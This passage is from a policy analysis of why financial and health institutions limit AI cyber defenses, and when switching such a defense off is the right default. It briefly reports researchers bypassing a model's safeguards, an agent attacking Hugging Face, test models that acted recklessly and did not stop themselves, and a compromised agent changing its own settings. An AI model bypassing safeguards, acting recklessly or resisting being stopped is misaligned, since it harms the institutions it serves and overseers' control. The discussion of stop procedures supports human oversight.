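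The ESRB concedes that such rules can slow defenders down, and lists them alongside other constraints, including slow suppliers, open-source projects with too few maintainers, and old systems designed without security in mind. It does not estimate how much delay each one causes.

The EU's AI Act restricts AI defenses less than many buyers might expect. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. But its introductory text, which guides interpretation, says that components intended solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. A utility's system would be more likely to count as high-risk if it both detected intruders and adjusted the pumps. The act's high-risk category for credit scoring also excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

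### The 35-day patch cycle

NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American power grid, has a rule on patching called CIP-007. It applies to computer systems whose failure could have a medium or high impact on the grid. At least once every 35 days, a utility must check for new security patches and decide which apply to its systems. It then has another 35 days to install each of those patches or write a dated plan for reducing the risk without it.

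A patch released the day after a check can therefore wait about 70 days without breaking the rule, and longer if the utility writes a plan. That is far too slow if attackers start within hours. But both periods are maximums, so a utility may patch on the first day.

The standard can still encourage delay. A utility that plans its staffing and audits around a monthly cycle has little reason to build a daily one. A companion standard, CIP-010, requires utilities to keep a record of the software on these systems and, except in emergencies, to test changes to the highest-impact systems before making them. An AI defense that its supplier updates several times a day is hard to fit into that process.

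NERC's rules on detection are becoming more demanding. CIP-015, which the US energy regulator approved in 2025, will require utilities to look for unusual traffic inside their most important control networks. Software that learns what normal traffic looks like is an obvious way to comply, though the standard does not require AI.

### Medical devices and patient data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has said for years that manufacturers usually don't need its review for changes made to a medical device only to strengthen cybersecurity, but many hospital staff believe it must approve every security patch. A law passed in December 2022 even requires makers of new connected devices to plan how they will find and fix security flaws, and to release patches for the most dangerous ones as soon as possible.

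In practice, the hospital depends on the manufacturer. Detection software could slow an infusion pump and harm a patient, so the hospital can't safely install it until the manufacturer has tested the two together. If the manufacturer has no commercial reason to run that test, the pump itself stays unprotected. The hospital can still put the pump on a separate part of the network and use AI to watch its traffic, without changing the pump.

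HIPAA, the main US law on health data, requires hospitals to record and examine activity on systems that hold patients' electronic records. AI can help with this, but if the logs contain patient information, an outside AI company must first sign a contract accepting legal duties to protect that information. A security analyst therefore can't just paste those logs into a public chatbot during an attack. The hospital can sign the contract in advance or run a model on its own computers.

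Privacy rules may be a bigger obstacle to AI than security rules. In the UK regulators' 2024 survey, financial firms ranked data protection and privacy as the largest regulatory constraint on their use of AI, ahead of the rules on resilience, cybersecurity and outside suppliers, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024). That ranking covers AI for every purpose and may not hold for security tools, since a model that examines a firewall's settings uses less sensitive personal data than one that decides on loans.

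None of these American or European rules bans AI defenses, and several require the kind of monitoring that AI does well. The rules mostly add time and paperwork before an institution can deploy or change a tool.

### What supervisors asked for in 2026

Crisanto and colleagues reviewed what financial authorities in 11 jurisdictions (counting the EU as one) published in response to Mythos Preview. Germany's and Japan's authorities called for faster patching. The European Central Bank asked banks to use existing AI tools to look for flaws, including minor ones, which comes close to asking them to deploy AI defenses. Hong Kong's authorities told banks to review their defenses on the assumption that attacks will arrive at machine speed.

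Supervisors have not made frontier AI compulsory. Crisanto and colleagues write that firms "may not be required to adopt frontier AI models" for cyber resilience, though they may need to consider how AI defenses fit into their plans. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants banks to remain free to adopt AI in ways that suit their business.

The UK has gone somewhat further in encouraging adoption. Two months after the joint statement by the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury, the government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) called wider use of AI a "strategic imperative". The FCA's later review encourages firms to consider using frontier AI themselves, according to the law firm Linklaters. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will also include frontier AI threats in its 2027 test of how firms cope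 with disruption. A bank that has left its defenses unused may do worse in that test.

Public statements do not show what an individual inspector tells a bank. A supervisor can call for speed in a speech while an inspector criticizes the bank for a missing test record. In its review, the FCA asks for both speed and stability, according to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, and a nervous bank can read that as a reason to slow down.

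Supervisors favor restraint most clearly in how much authority to give AI. Crisanto and colleagues conclude that wider use of autonomous AI calls for limits on what agents can access, human approval for high-impact actions, and reliable ways to stop the agents. A bank that requires human approval before its software isolates the payments server is following that advice.

### Price

Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorganChase, has compared paying AI companies for protection against AI threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists". PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026) reports that banks are increasingly frustrated with the cost of this protection.

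The remark is better evidence of resentment than of refusal, since JPMorganChase was a launch partner in Project Glasswing and can afford the tools. The comparison is only partly fair. AI companies do profit from defending against a danger they helped create, but an attacker can use an open model from a different developer, so a bank does not reduce the danger by refusing to buy.

Reading code with a frontier model is fairly cheap. Suppose a bank has 10 million lines of code, at about ten tokens a line. At $8 per million input tokens, Claude Mythos 5.2 could read all of it once for $800. A thorough search might read it 50 times, for $40,000, plus the charge for the model's output, which is priced higher per token. If the search produced 500 findings and an engineer earning $100 an hour spent four hours on each, checking them would cost $200,000, before the bank paid for any repairs.

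Many firms' budgets make even this difficult. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 53% of the financial firms it surveyed spend less than $100,000 a year on AI of all kinds. Price probably explains much of the non-use among small institutions but very little among the largest banks.

### Old systems and scarce staff

Cambridge Judge Business School's summary *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* names data quality, talent and old systems as the main constraints on AI in finance. Hospitals have at least as much trouble with old systems. In a 2023 review of hospital cybersecurity, the US health department reported that 96% of hospitals were running software that its makers no longer supported or that had known flaws. Modern detection software may not run on these systems, and a scanner that finds a new flaw in them is of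 limited use if nobody will write the fix.

Round-the-clock staffing takes a larger share of revenue at small institutions. A week has 168 hours, and one analyst covers about 35 of them after holidays and training, so keeping one person on watch at all times takes about five analysts. At $120,000 each, they cost $600,000 a year, which is 0.06% of revenue for a bank with $1 billion in revenue and 2% for a hospital with $30 million.

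Monitor-only mode needs those five people, so a small hospital that can't afford them gives up more than a large bank does by not letting its software act on its own. The hospital also has nobody on hand to reconnect a ward that the software cut off by mistake, so its hesitation may still be reasonable. Many such hospitals would do better to pay an outside company to watch the alerts, if they can afford it.

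Scarce staff may also explain a gap in IBM's study. More than half of the organizations reported using AI agents to detect and contain threats, but only 18% used them to manage security flaws. IBM does not make clear whether those are shares of all the organizations or only of those with AI. If fear of the tools were the main reason for holding back, organizations would probably use agents less for containing threats, which is usually riskier, than for managing flaws. More likely, suppliers add AI to detection products that institutions already own, while every flaw an agent finds creates work for engineers who are already behind. Some agents that manage flaws also install patches, and caution would better explain why institutions hold back from using those.

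### Who gets the blame

British regulators have punished both outages and break-ins. The bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022 and its former chief information officer £81,620 the next year. They fined Tesco Bank £16.4 million in 2018 for failings that let criminals steal from its customers' accounts.

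Two cases are too few to show which kind of failure regulators punish more severely, and TSB's outage affected far more people. But an executive who remembers both cases will notice that a change somebody approved led to a personal fine, while inaction is harder to trace to one person.

Suppliers' contracts can add to the worry. Delta Air Lines said that the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 cost it $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the single-digit millions. A hospital that gives software the power to isolate machines should expect to bear most of the loss if the software is wrong.

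Fear of blame can look like precaution from the outside, but the two need different remedies. Better evidence about error rates should persuade an executive who fears for patients, while one who fears a fine needs to know how the regulator will treat an honest mistake. Crisanto and colleagues report one proposal from the Institute of International Finance, a trade group for banks, which wants planned downtime for urgent patches to count as responsible security practice rather than an operational failure.

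### How much is really caution

Organizations that don't use AI defenses at all seem to be held back mostly by a lack of money and staff, and by old systems. IBM's one in four includes organizations that used no automation at all, even the simple kind that carries little risk. Lack of awareness no longer explains this well. In a May 2026 follow-up to IBM's study, 78% of the organizations that replied knew about frontier models such as Mythos. In a Bank of England and FCA survey that Financial News reported in November, 88% of respondents expected such models' cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

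Many institutions could not use frontier models in the spring of 2026 because they lacked access, and foreign institutions were shut out again in June. But lack of access was never the reason an institution didn't have ordinary detection software.

Caution is a much better explanation when institutions own tools but don't allow them to act. They have already bought and installed the software, so price and access are no longer obstacles. In the UK survey, 40% of respondents named information security and operational resilience as major constraints on AI from outside suppliers, and 34% said they could not see enough of how such systems work. These are precautionary reasons, although the question covered AI in general. Some monitor-only settings will have other causes, such as a default that nobody changed or a trial that nobody finished.

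Regulation seems to be a contributing cause more often than the main one. In the UK, 32% of organizations extensively use AI and automation in security, according to IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026). IBM's *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach* (2026) reports that 68% of organizations in India make limited or no use of them, which also leaves 32% for extensive use. The two countries regulate their institutions differently, so the match is a small piece of evidence that national rules are not decisive. But IBM studied only 602 organizations worldwide. If each country's sample had 40 of them, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, so the two countries could still differ widely.

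Rules could still matter a great deal for particular tools. A hospital may easily install detection software on office computers but find it impossible to install on infusion pumps. An average across all tools and industries would not show this difference.

### How to find out

A supervisor could use a short questionnaire to ask institutions what share of machines each AI defense covers, which actions it may take without approval, who set those limits and when that person will review them. An institution that names a specific fear, a test and a decision date is being cautious. If there is no review date and nobody remembers who chose the limits, the institution has probably just neglected the tool.

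Institutions may say they are still validating a tool when they can't afford the staff to run it, because caution sounds better. An experiment would help to separate caution from a lack of money or staff. Suppose a health department finds 200 small hospitals without detection software and offers a random half of them a free license and an outside company to watch the alerts. If 70 of the 100 hospitals with the offer had the software a year later, compared with 10 of the others, cost and staffing would have been the obstacle for about 60 in every 100 hospitals. Researchers could then interview the 30 that turned down the offer about caution, liability and old equipment.

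Researchers could test whether regulation makes institutions hold back by comparing power plants just above and just below 1,500 megawatts, the capacity at which a plant generally falls under the stricter patching rule. Plants near that threshold should have similar equipment and budgets. If the larger plants were slower to install patches or gave their AI defenses less authority, the rule would be a likely cause. If they were faster, the rule would be doing more good than harm. The comparison would be imperfect because some owners separate the control systems within a large plant so that none of them reaches the threshold.

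Supervisors could also test directly whether fear of blame holds banks back. A bank regulator could promise in writing not to treat a brief, well-documented isolation of a healthy machine as a failure of control. If it made this promise to a randomly chosen half of its banks six months before the rest, it could compare how many in each group moved their software out of monitor-only mode during those six months. A large difference would mean that many banks had held back for fear of the regulator, and that a written promise could change their decision.

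## When switching an AI defense off is the wrong safe default

An executive who fears blame may treat "off" as the one setting that nobody has to justify. That instinct is sound for many machines. If something goes wrong with a metal press, the operator hits the red button. Stopping the press removes the danger because nothing else in the room could crush a hand. Railway brakes work the same way automatically. They stay released only while the air pipe along the train holds its pressure, so a burst hose stops the train.

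Some machines protect against an outside danger, and stopping them removes that protection. Most electric motors have a breaker that cuts the power before they overheat. But the US electrical code requires a fire pump's breaker to keep supplying power even when the motor stalls, because a pump that burns out while fighting a fire is more useful than one that shuts down to avoid damage.

### One switch for two dangers

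Detection software can hurt a bank's customers by isolating a server, and switching the software off removes that danger. But its monitoring also holds attackers back, and attackers carry on working when the software is off.

Engineers who distrust an AI defense's decisions can often put it in monitor-only mode, where it still detects threats but doesn't act on them. This doesn't work if the software is crashing the computers it runs on, or if an attacker controls it.

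Someone also has to decide what happens to the network when a defense stops. Some security devices inspect all traffic as it passes through them. When such a device stops working, it can "fail open", which lets traffic continue without inspection, or "fail closed", which stops all traffic. If a device that inspects a bank's payment traffic fails open, payments continue but attackers can get through. If it fails closed, the bank has stopped its own payments. Ireland's health service in effect chose to fail closed when it switched off its remaining systems in May 2021.

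Stopping an AI agent halfway through a job can do damage. If someone stops an agent that has canceled stolen passwords on 300 accounts but issued new ones for only 120, 180 people can't log in. A safe stop has to finish or reverse the step in progress. The institution also needs to know whether machines the software has already isolated will stay isolated, because automatically reconnecting them all could let an intruder back into the network.

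### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act recognizes that a halt can be unsafe. The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". They must also be able to override the system or decide not to use it. The article does not define a safe state or specify when anyone should press the button.

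Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so it doesn't cover most tools meant purely for cybersecurity. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives one example of an excluded tool, software that watches a power grid's communication networks for intruders, but that software only alerts staff and runs separately from the systems that control the grid. The Commission does classify AI as high-risk when it looks for anomalies in a grid's operating data to support decisions about shutdowns. Software that can disconnect a grid controller during an attack falls somewhere between these two examples.

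Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a July 2026 amendment, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A supplier that sells its tool purely as cybersecurity would therefore probably avoid the stop-button requirement, even if the tool can disconnect a controller. The duties for high-risk infrastructure systems will not apply until December 2, 2027, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* adds that AI built into some regulated products, such as rail systems, can count as high-risk by another route.

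A utility that wants a reliable way to switch off its AI defense will therefore usually have to negotiate for one. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) suggests that contracts specify when the operator can disable AI features, and that buyers ask whether a product works without a constant connection to its supplier. CISA wrote this voluntary guidance with eight other agencies, including the FBI and the British and German cybersecurity agencies, for companies that use AI in operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment.

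CISA also wants operators to decide in advance how poor an AI system's performance must be before they return to conventional automation or manual control. The change should not disrupt critical operations.

Falling back to a system without AI is easier at a water plant than in a security team. A plant that adds AI to its pumps usually still has the old controller. A bank that replaced its fixed detection rules and half its analysts with AI three years ago has nothing to go back to unless it deliberately kept part of the old setup.

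### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complied by disabling both models for every customer. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time.

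Other accounts differ on who lost access. Crisanto and colleagues write that Anthropic cut off foreign users. The ESRB describes a suspension for all customers in one passage and a restriction to US nationals in another. Anthropic is the best authority on whom it cut off, and its account that all customers lost access matches Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

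The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The government gave no details of its national security concern in its letter, so outsiders cannot judge whether it knew of something worse.

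Defenders had just gotten what was probably the best tool for finding flaws when they lost it. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the administration to lift the ban, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that on June 26 the government let more than 100 American institutions, including banks and infrastructure providers, use Mythos 5 again. Other customers waited until July 1, which was 19 days after the order.

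They had several tools to fall back on. Anthropic's other models kept working, including Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* names it as one of the models behind Claude Security's scans at the time. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public and the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected organizations. It is less clear whether Glasswing partners could still use the older Mythos Preview. Anthropic's assurance about its other models would cover it, but the ESRB described the program as "effectively halted".

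Nobody seems to have linked an intrusion to the withdrawal, but that is only weak evidence that it did no harm, because even a large effect could have gone unnoticed. Suppose 150 organizations each faced an extra 0.8% monthly chance of a serious intrusion while the models were off. Over 19 days, that comes to about 0.8 extra intrusions in total, with a 47% chance of none.

The real effect was probably much smaller. After three days, hardly anyone could have been relying on the new models to catch intruders, and a bank that finds a flaw in its code 19 days late usually suffers no harm from the delay. The same order might do more damage now because Anthropic moved Claude Security's scans to Mythos 5 in August. Losing that model would interrupt the scans until the company switched them back to an older one.

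The government could have spared American defenders most of the loss. The reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos 5's users were a small group of known organizations that already had a version with fewer safeguards. An exemption like the one of June 26 might therefore have been possible from the start, although Anthropic would still have had to deal with those organizations' foreign employees. Anthropic believes governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

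Some of the loss continued after the order ended. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. When the filter blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. This disrupts defenders much less than a full shutoff, because a weaker model still does some of the work.

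### A price for "off"

An institution that can choose for itself can repeat the imaginary bank's comparison every month to work out how dangerous the tool must be to justify switching it off. In an invented example, a hospital group has a 1.2% monthly chance of a $50 million intrusion with its AI defense on and a 2% chance with it off. Switching it off therefore adds $400,000 a month in expected losses (0.8% of $50 million). If the tool failed badly, for example by disconnecting the clinical systems at every hospital in the group, the loss would be $40 million. The group should switch the tool off once it thinks the monthly chance of such a failure exceeds 1%, because 1% of $40 million is also $400,000.

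If the neighboring hospitals use the same product and would fail on the same day, ambulances would have nowhere else to go. The loss would then double to $80 million, and the threshold would fall to 0.5%. A supervisor should therefore want a widely shared tool switched off sooner than one that a single hospital uses.

The cost of "off" also depends on the fallback.

| Fallback while the tool is off | Monthly chance of an intrusion | Monthly cost of "off" | Switch off above (failure costs $40 million) | Switch off above (failure costs $80 million) |
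|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night shift and simpler detection software | 1.4% | $100,000 | 0.25% | 0.125% |
| Day staff only | 2% | $400,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Almost nobody | 4% | $1.4 million | 3.5% | 1.75% |

The group can stop the tool over a fairly small doubt if it has a good fallback. If almost nobody were left to take over, it would have to keep running the tool even if it believed there was a 3% chance of the tool causing a disaster that month. The strong precautionary principle would require switching the tool off in both cases, because it gives no weight to the harm that switching it off would cause.

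No hospital can measure these chances precisely. At 1% a month, a tool fails badly about once in eight years, and its supplier will have changed it many times by then. The group would have to estimate the risk from smaller mistakes, such as how often the tool isolates a healthy laptop. That estimate would be too rough to distinguish a 0.9% risk from a 1.1% risk, so the rule is mainly useful for showing what would change the decision.

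### Settings between on and off

Suppose the group now puts the chance of a bad failure at 1.5% a month. The group should then prefer "off" to "on" under the rule, but those are rarely the only choices. The table adds three others, also with invented numbers.

| Setting | Wait before an infected machine is cut off | Monthly chance of an intrusion | Expected loss from intrusions | Expected loss from the tool | Total |
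|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully on | Seconds | 1.2% | $600,000 | $600,000 | $1.2 million |
| Narrower permissions | Seconds for office computers, longer for the rest | 1.3% | $650,000 | $60,000 | $710,000 |
| Human approval | 10 minutes | 1.4% | $700,000 | $80,000 | $780,000 |
| Monitor-only mode | 90 minutes at night | 1.7% | $850,000 | $40,000 | $890,000 |
| Off | Until someone notices the attack another way | 2% | $1 million | None | $1 million |

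"Off" beats "on" by $200,000 a month, yet all three settings in between beat "off". Their order could easily change at a real institution.

Narrower permissions work best here because the software can still act within seconds on the office computers where most of this group's intrusions start. It can't act that quickly on clinical servers, where wrongly isolating a machine would do the most harm. An attacker who gets straight onto a clinical server would benefit from the slower response.

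Requiring human approval delays the response by however long the approver takes. Ten minutes is quick enough against an average intruder but too slow against the fastest. If the approver is asleep and takes 50 minutes, the setting is little better than monitor-only mode. The hospital can also decide what the software does when nobody responds. It could isolate a laptop after five minutes unless somebody objects, but always wait for approval before touching a clinical server. CISA suggests involving people when a safety threshold or a second sensor gives reason for doubt, which would leave them fewer requests to judge.

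Monitor-only mode loses the most time of the three settings. The 90 minutes in the table is about how long the imaginary bank's night analyst would have needed. The tool still poses some risk in this mode, because a faulty update like CrowdStrike's can crash a computer even if the software isn't allowed to block anything.

Returning to an earlier version barely slows the defense once that version is running, although it will lack the newest detection rules. This helps only if an update introduced the fault. A hospital that uses a model on the supplier's computers also depends on the supplier to keep the old version available.

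Switching to a second supplier's tool causes no delay if the tool is already running. If the hospital still has to buy it, test it and connect it to the network, switching may take months. In June, an institution that OpenAI had already vetted was much better placed than one that first had to apply. But having two American suppliers offers limited protection against an American order. Crisanto and colleagues report that OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, and that it told the government who they were.

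### When to stop at once

There is still a very strong case for immediately stopping a capable model that may be under an attacker's control or is pursuing its task recklessly. A threshold of 1% a month is about one in 3,000 a day. One specific warning can indicate that much danger on a particular day, but general unease about AI hardly ever does.

Say the hospital group's engineers see the software logging in to the payroll system at 3 a.m. for no apparent reason. They think there is a 5% chance that it will cause the $40 million failure today. Leaving it on has an expected cost of $2 million, while a day without it costs about $13,000. They should stop it and investigate afterward, even though the suspicion will be wrong 19 times out of 20.

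These figures may understate the danger. The $40 million covers disconnected clinical systems, but an agent with the same access could copy every patient's records or break into other organizations, and stopping it later would not undo either. It could also do a lot of damage before anyone was sure something was wrong. The agent that attacked Hugging Face averaged one action every 25 seconds, and CISA warns that problems with AI that directly controls equipment can escalate before operators notice them. Anthropic's test incidents showed that engineers can't count on a reckless model to stop itself.

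The intermediate settings are much less useful here. Monitor-only mode is often a setting inside the software, so an attacker who controls the software may be able to change it. Permission limits help only if a separate system enforces them. To stop a compromised agent, engineers have to end the program, close its connections and cancel its login details, since a stolen password would otherwise still work. They also need to know which changes to reverse. CISA advises giving an AI system its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of people and ordinary machines, which would make its changes easier to find.

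A simple rule like "If in doubt, stop it" also has a practical advantage, because it is easy to remember. A technician working alone at 3 a.m. can't calculate expected losses, and may hesitate for fear of being blamed for a false alarm. The hospital can instead calculate these losses in advance, give the technician a short list of warning signs that always justify stopping, and promise that nobody will be punished for a false alarm.

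A serious weakness of such a simple rule is that an intruder who can plant a few odd log entries might trick the hospital into switching off its own defense. The fallback should therefore start as soon as the defense stops, and staff should treat an unexplained shutdown as a possible attack.

Stopping the tool also costs far more when attackers are already inside the network. If stopping it would raise the chance of a $50 million loss from 30% to 70%, the expected cost is $20 million. The engineers should then leave the tool running unless they think it is at least 50% likely to cause the $40 million failure. Cutting off the affected part of the network by hand may be better than either choice.

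### When nobody can switch it off

The cost of switching an AI defense off can rise each year without anyone deciding that it should. The hospital group spends $50,000 a month on a night shift. In any month when the AI defense is off, having the night shift and its simpler software saves the group $300,000 compared with having only day staff. If the defense is off for one month in 24, that saving averages only $12,500 a month, so a manager who sees the night shift only as a backup would cut it.

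After that cut, the threshold for switching off rises from 0.25% to 1%. If the next manager cuts most of the day staff for the same reason, the threshold rises to 3.5%. Both managers saved money, but the group can no longer safely stop a tool it has good reason to distrust. The calculation leaves out the work analysts do while the tool is on, such as approving its actions and noticing when it behaves strangely. It also leaves out the harm a failure would do to patients and neighboring hospitals.

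Several hospitals could share the cost of keeping an outside company on standby. This works well if their tools fail at different times, but if they all use the same product, they will all need help at once, and the company may not have enough staff to help them all.

Security analysts who spend two years approving an AI's conclusions get little practice reaching their own, so they can lose their skills even if they keep their jobs. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may leave staff unable to manage systems by hand when the AI fails. Something similar may have happened to doctors at four Polish clinics. After they got used to AI assistance, they found precancerous growths in 22% of the colonoscopies they performed without it, down from 28% before the AI was introduced. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall, and nobody seems to have made a similar measurement among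 security analysts.

Dependence also makes it harder for suppliers and supervisors to shut a defense off. In June 2026 the government could withdraw two models at a few hours' notice without any known disaster, partly because they were three days old. If a similar model had been guarding 500 hospitals at night for two years, an official who learned of a dangerous fault might not have dared to order it off. People who want AI defenses to be easy to stop therefore have good reason to oppose deploying them faster than institutions can maintain a fallback.

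### Choosing a default and practicing the stop

"Off" is the right default for a tool that can take damaging actions without approval and has an unknown error rate, provided something else replaces it within minutes. It is also the right default for any tool that shows specific signs of having been taken over or of behaving recklessly. The case for switching a tool off is stronger if many institutions would fail together.

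Leaving an AI defense on is the better default when it mainly monitors, a separate system limits what it can do, and few people would be monitoring without it. The clearest example is detection software at a hospital with no security staff at night. If the hospital begins to distrust the software, it should first remove the software's control over clinical systems and keep the alerts, which an outside company can respond to. The default matters much less for a code scanner, because a week without one seldom does much harm.

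An institution needs to be able to stop the tool whichever default it chooses. Even if it normally keeps the tool on, it will need to stop it if an attacker gains control. An institution that switches the tool off at the first doubt needs a working fallback. The supplier or a government may withdraw the tool at short notice under either default.

Practicing the shutdown is fairly cheap. Having the tool off costs the hospital group an expected $400,000 a month, or about $550 an hour, so each quarterly four-hour drill adds about $2,200 in expected losses, plus the fees of testers hired to try to spread through the network while the tool is off. The group should vary the dates so that attackers cannot plan around them, and hold some drills at night. It should time how long staff take to cancel the tool's login details and to isolate the first machine by hand. It should also practice the restart,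 because after a day off the software will have a backlog of alerts and may lack a record of which machines have changed.

A drill can also correct the estimates used to set the default. If the testers reach a clinical server before anyone on the night shift reacts, the group learns that switching the tool off is riskier than it assumed, while it can still switch the tool back on.
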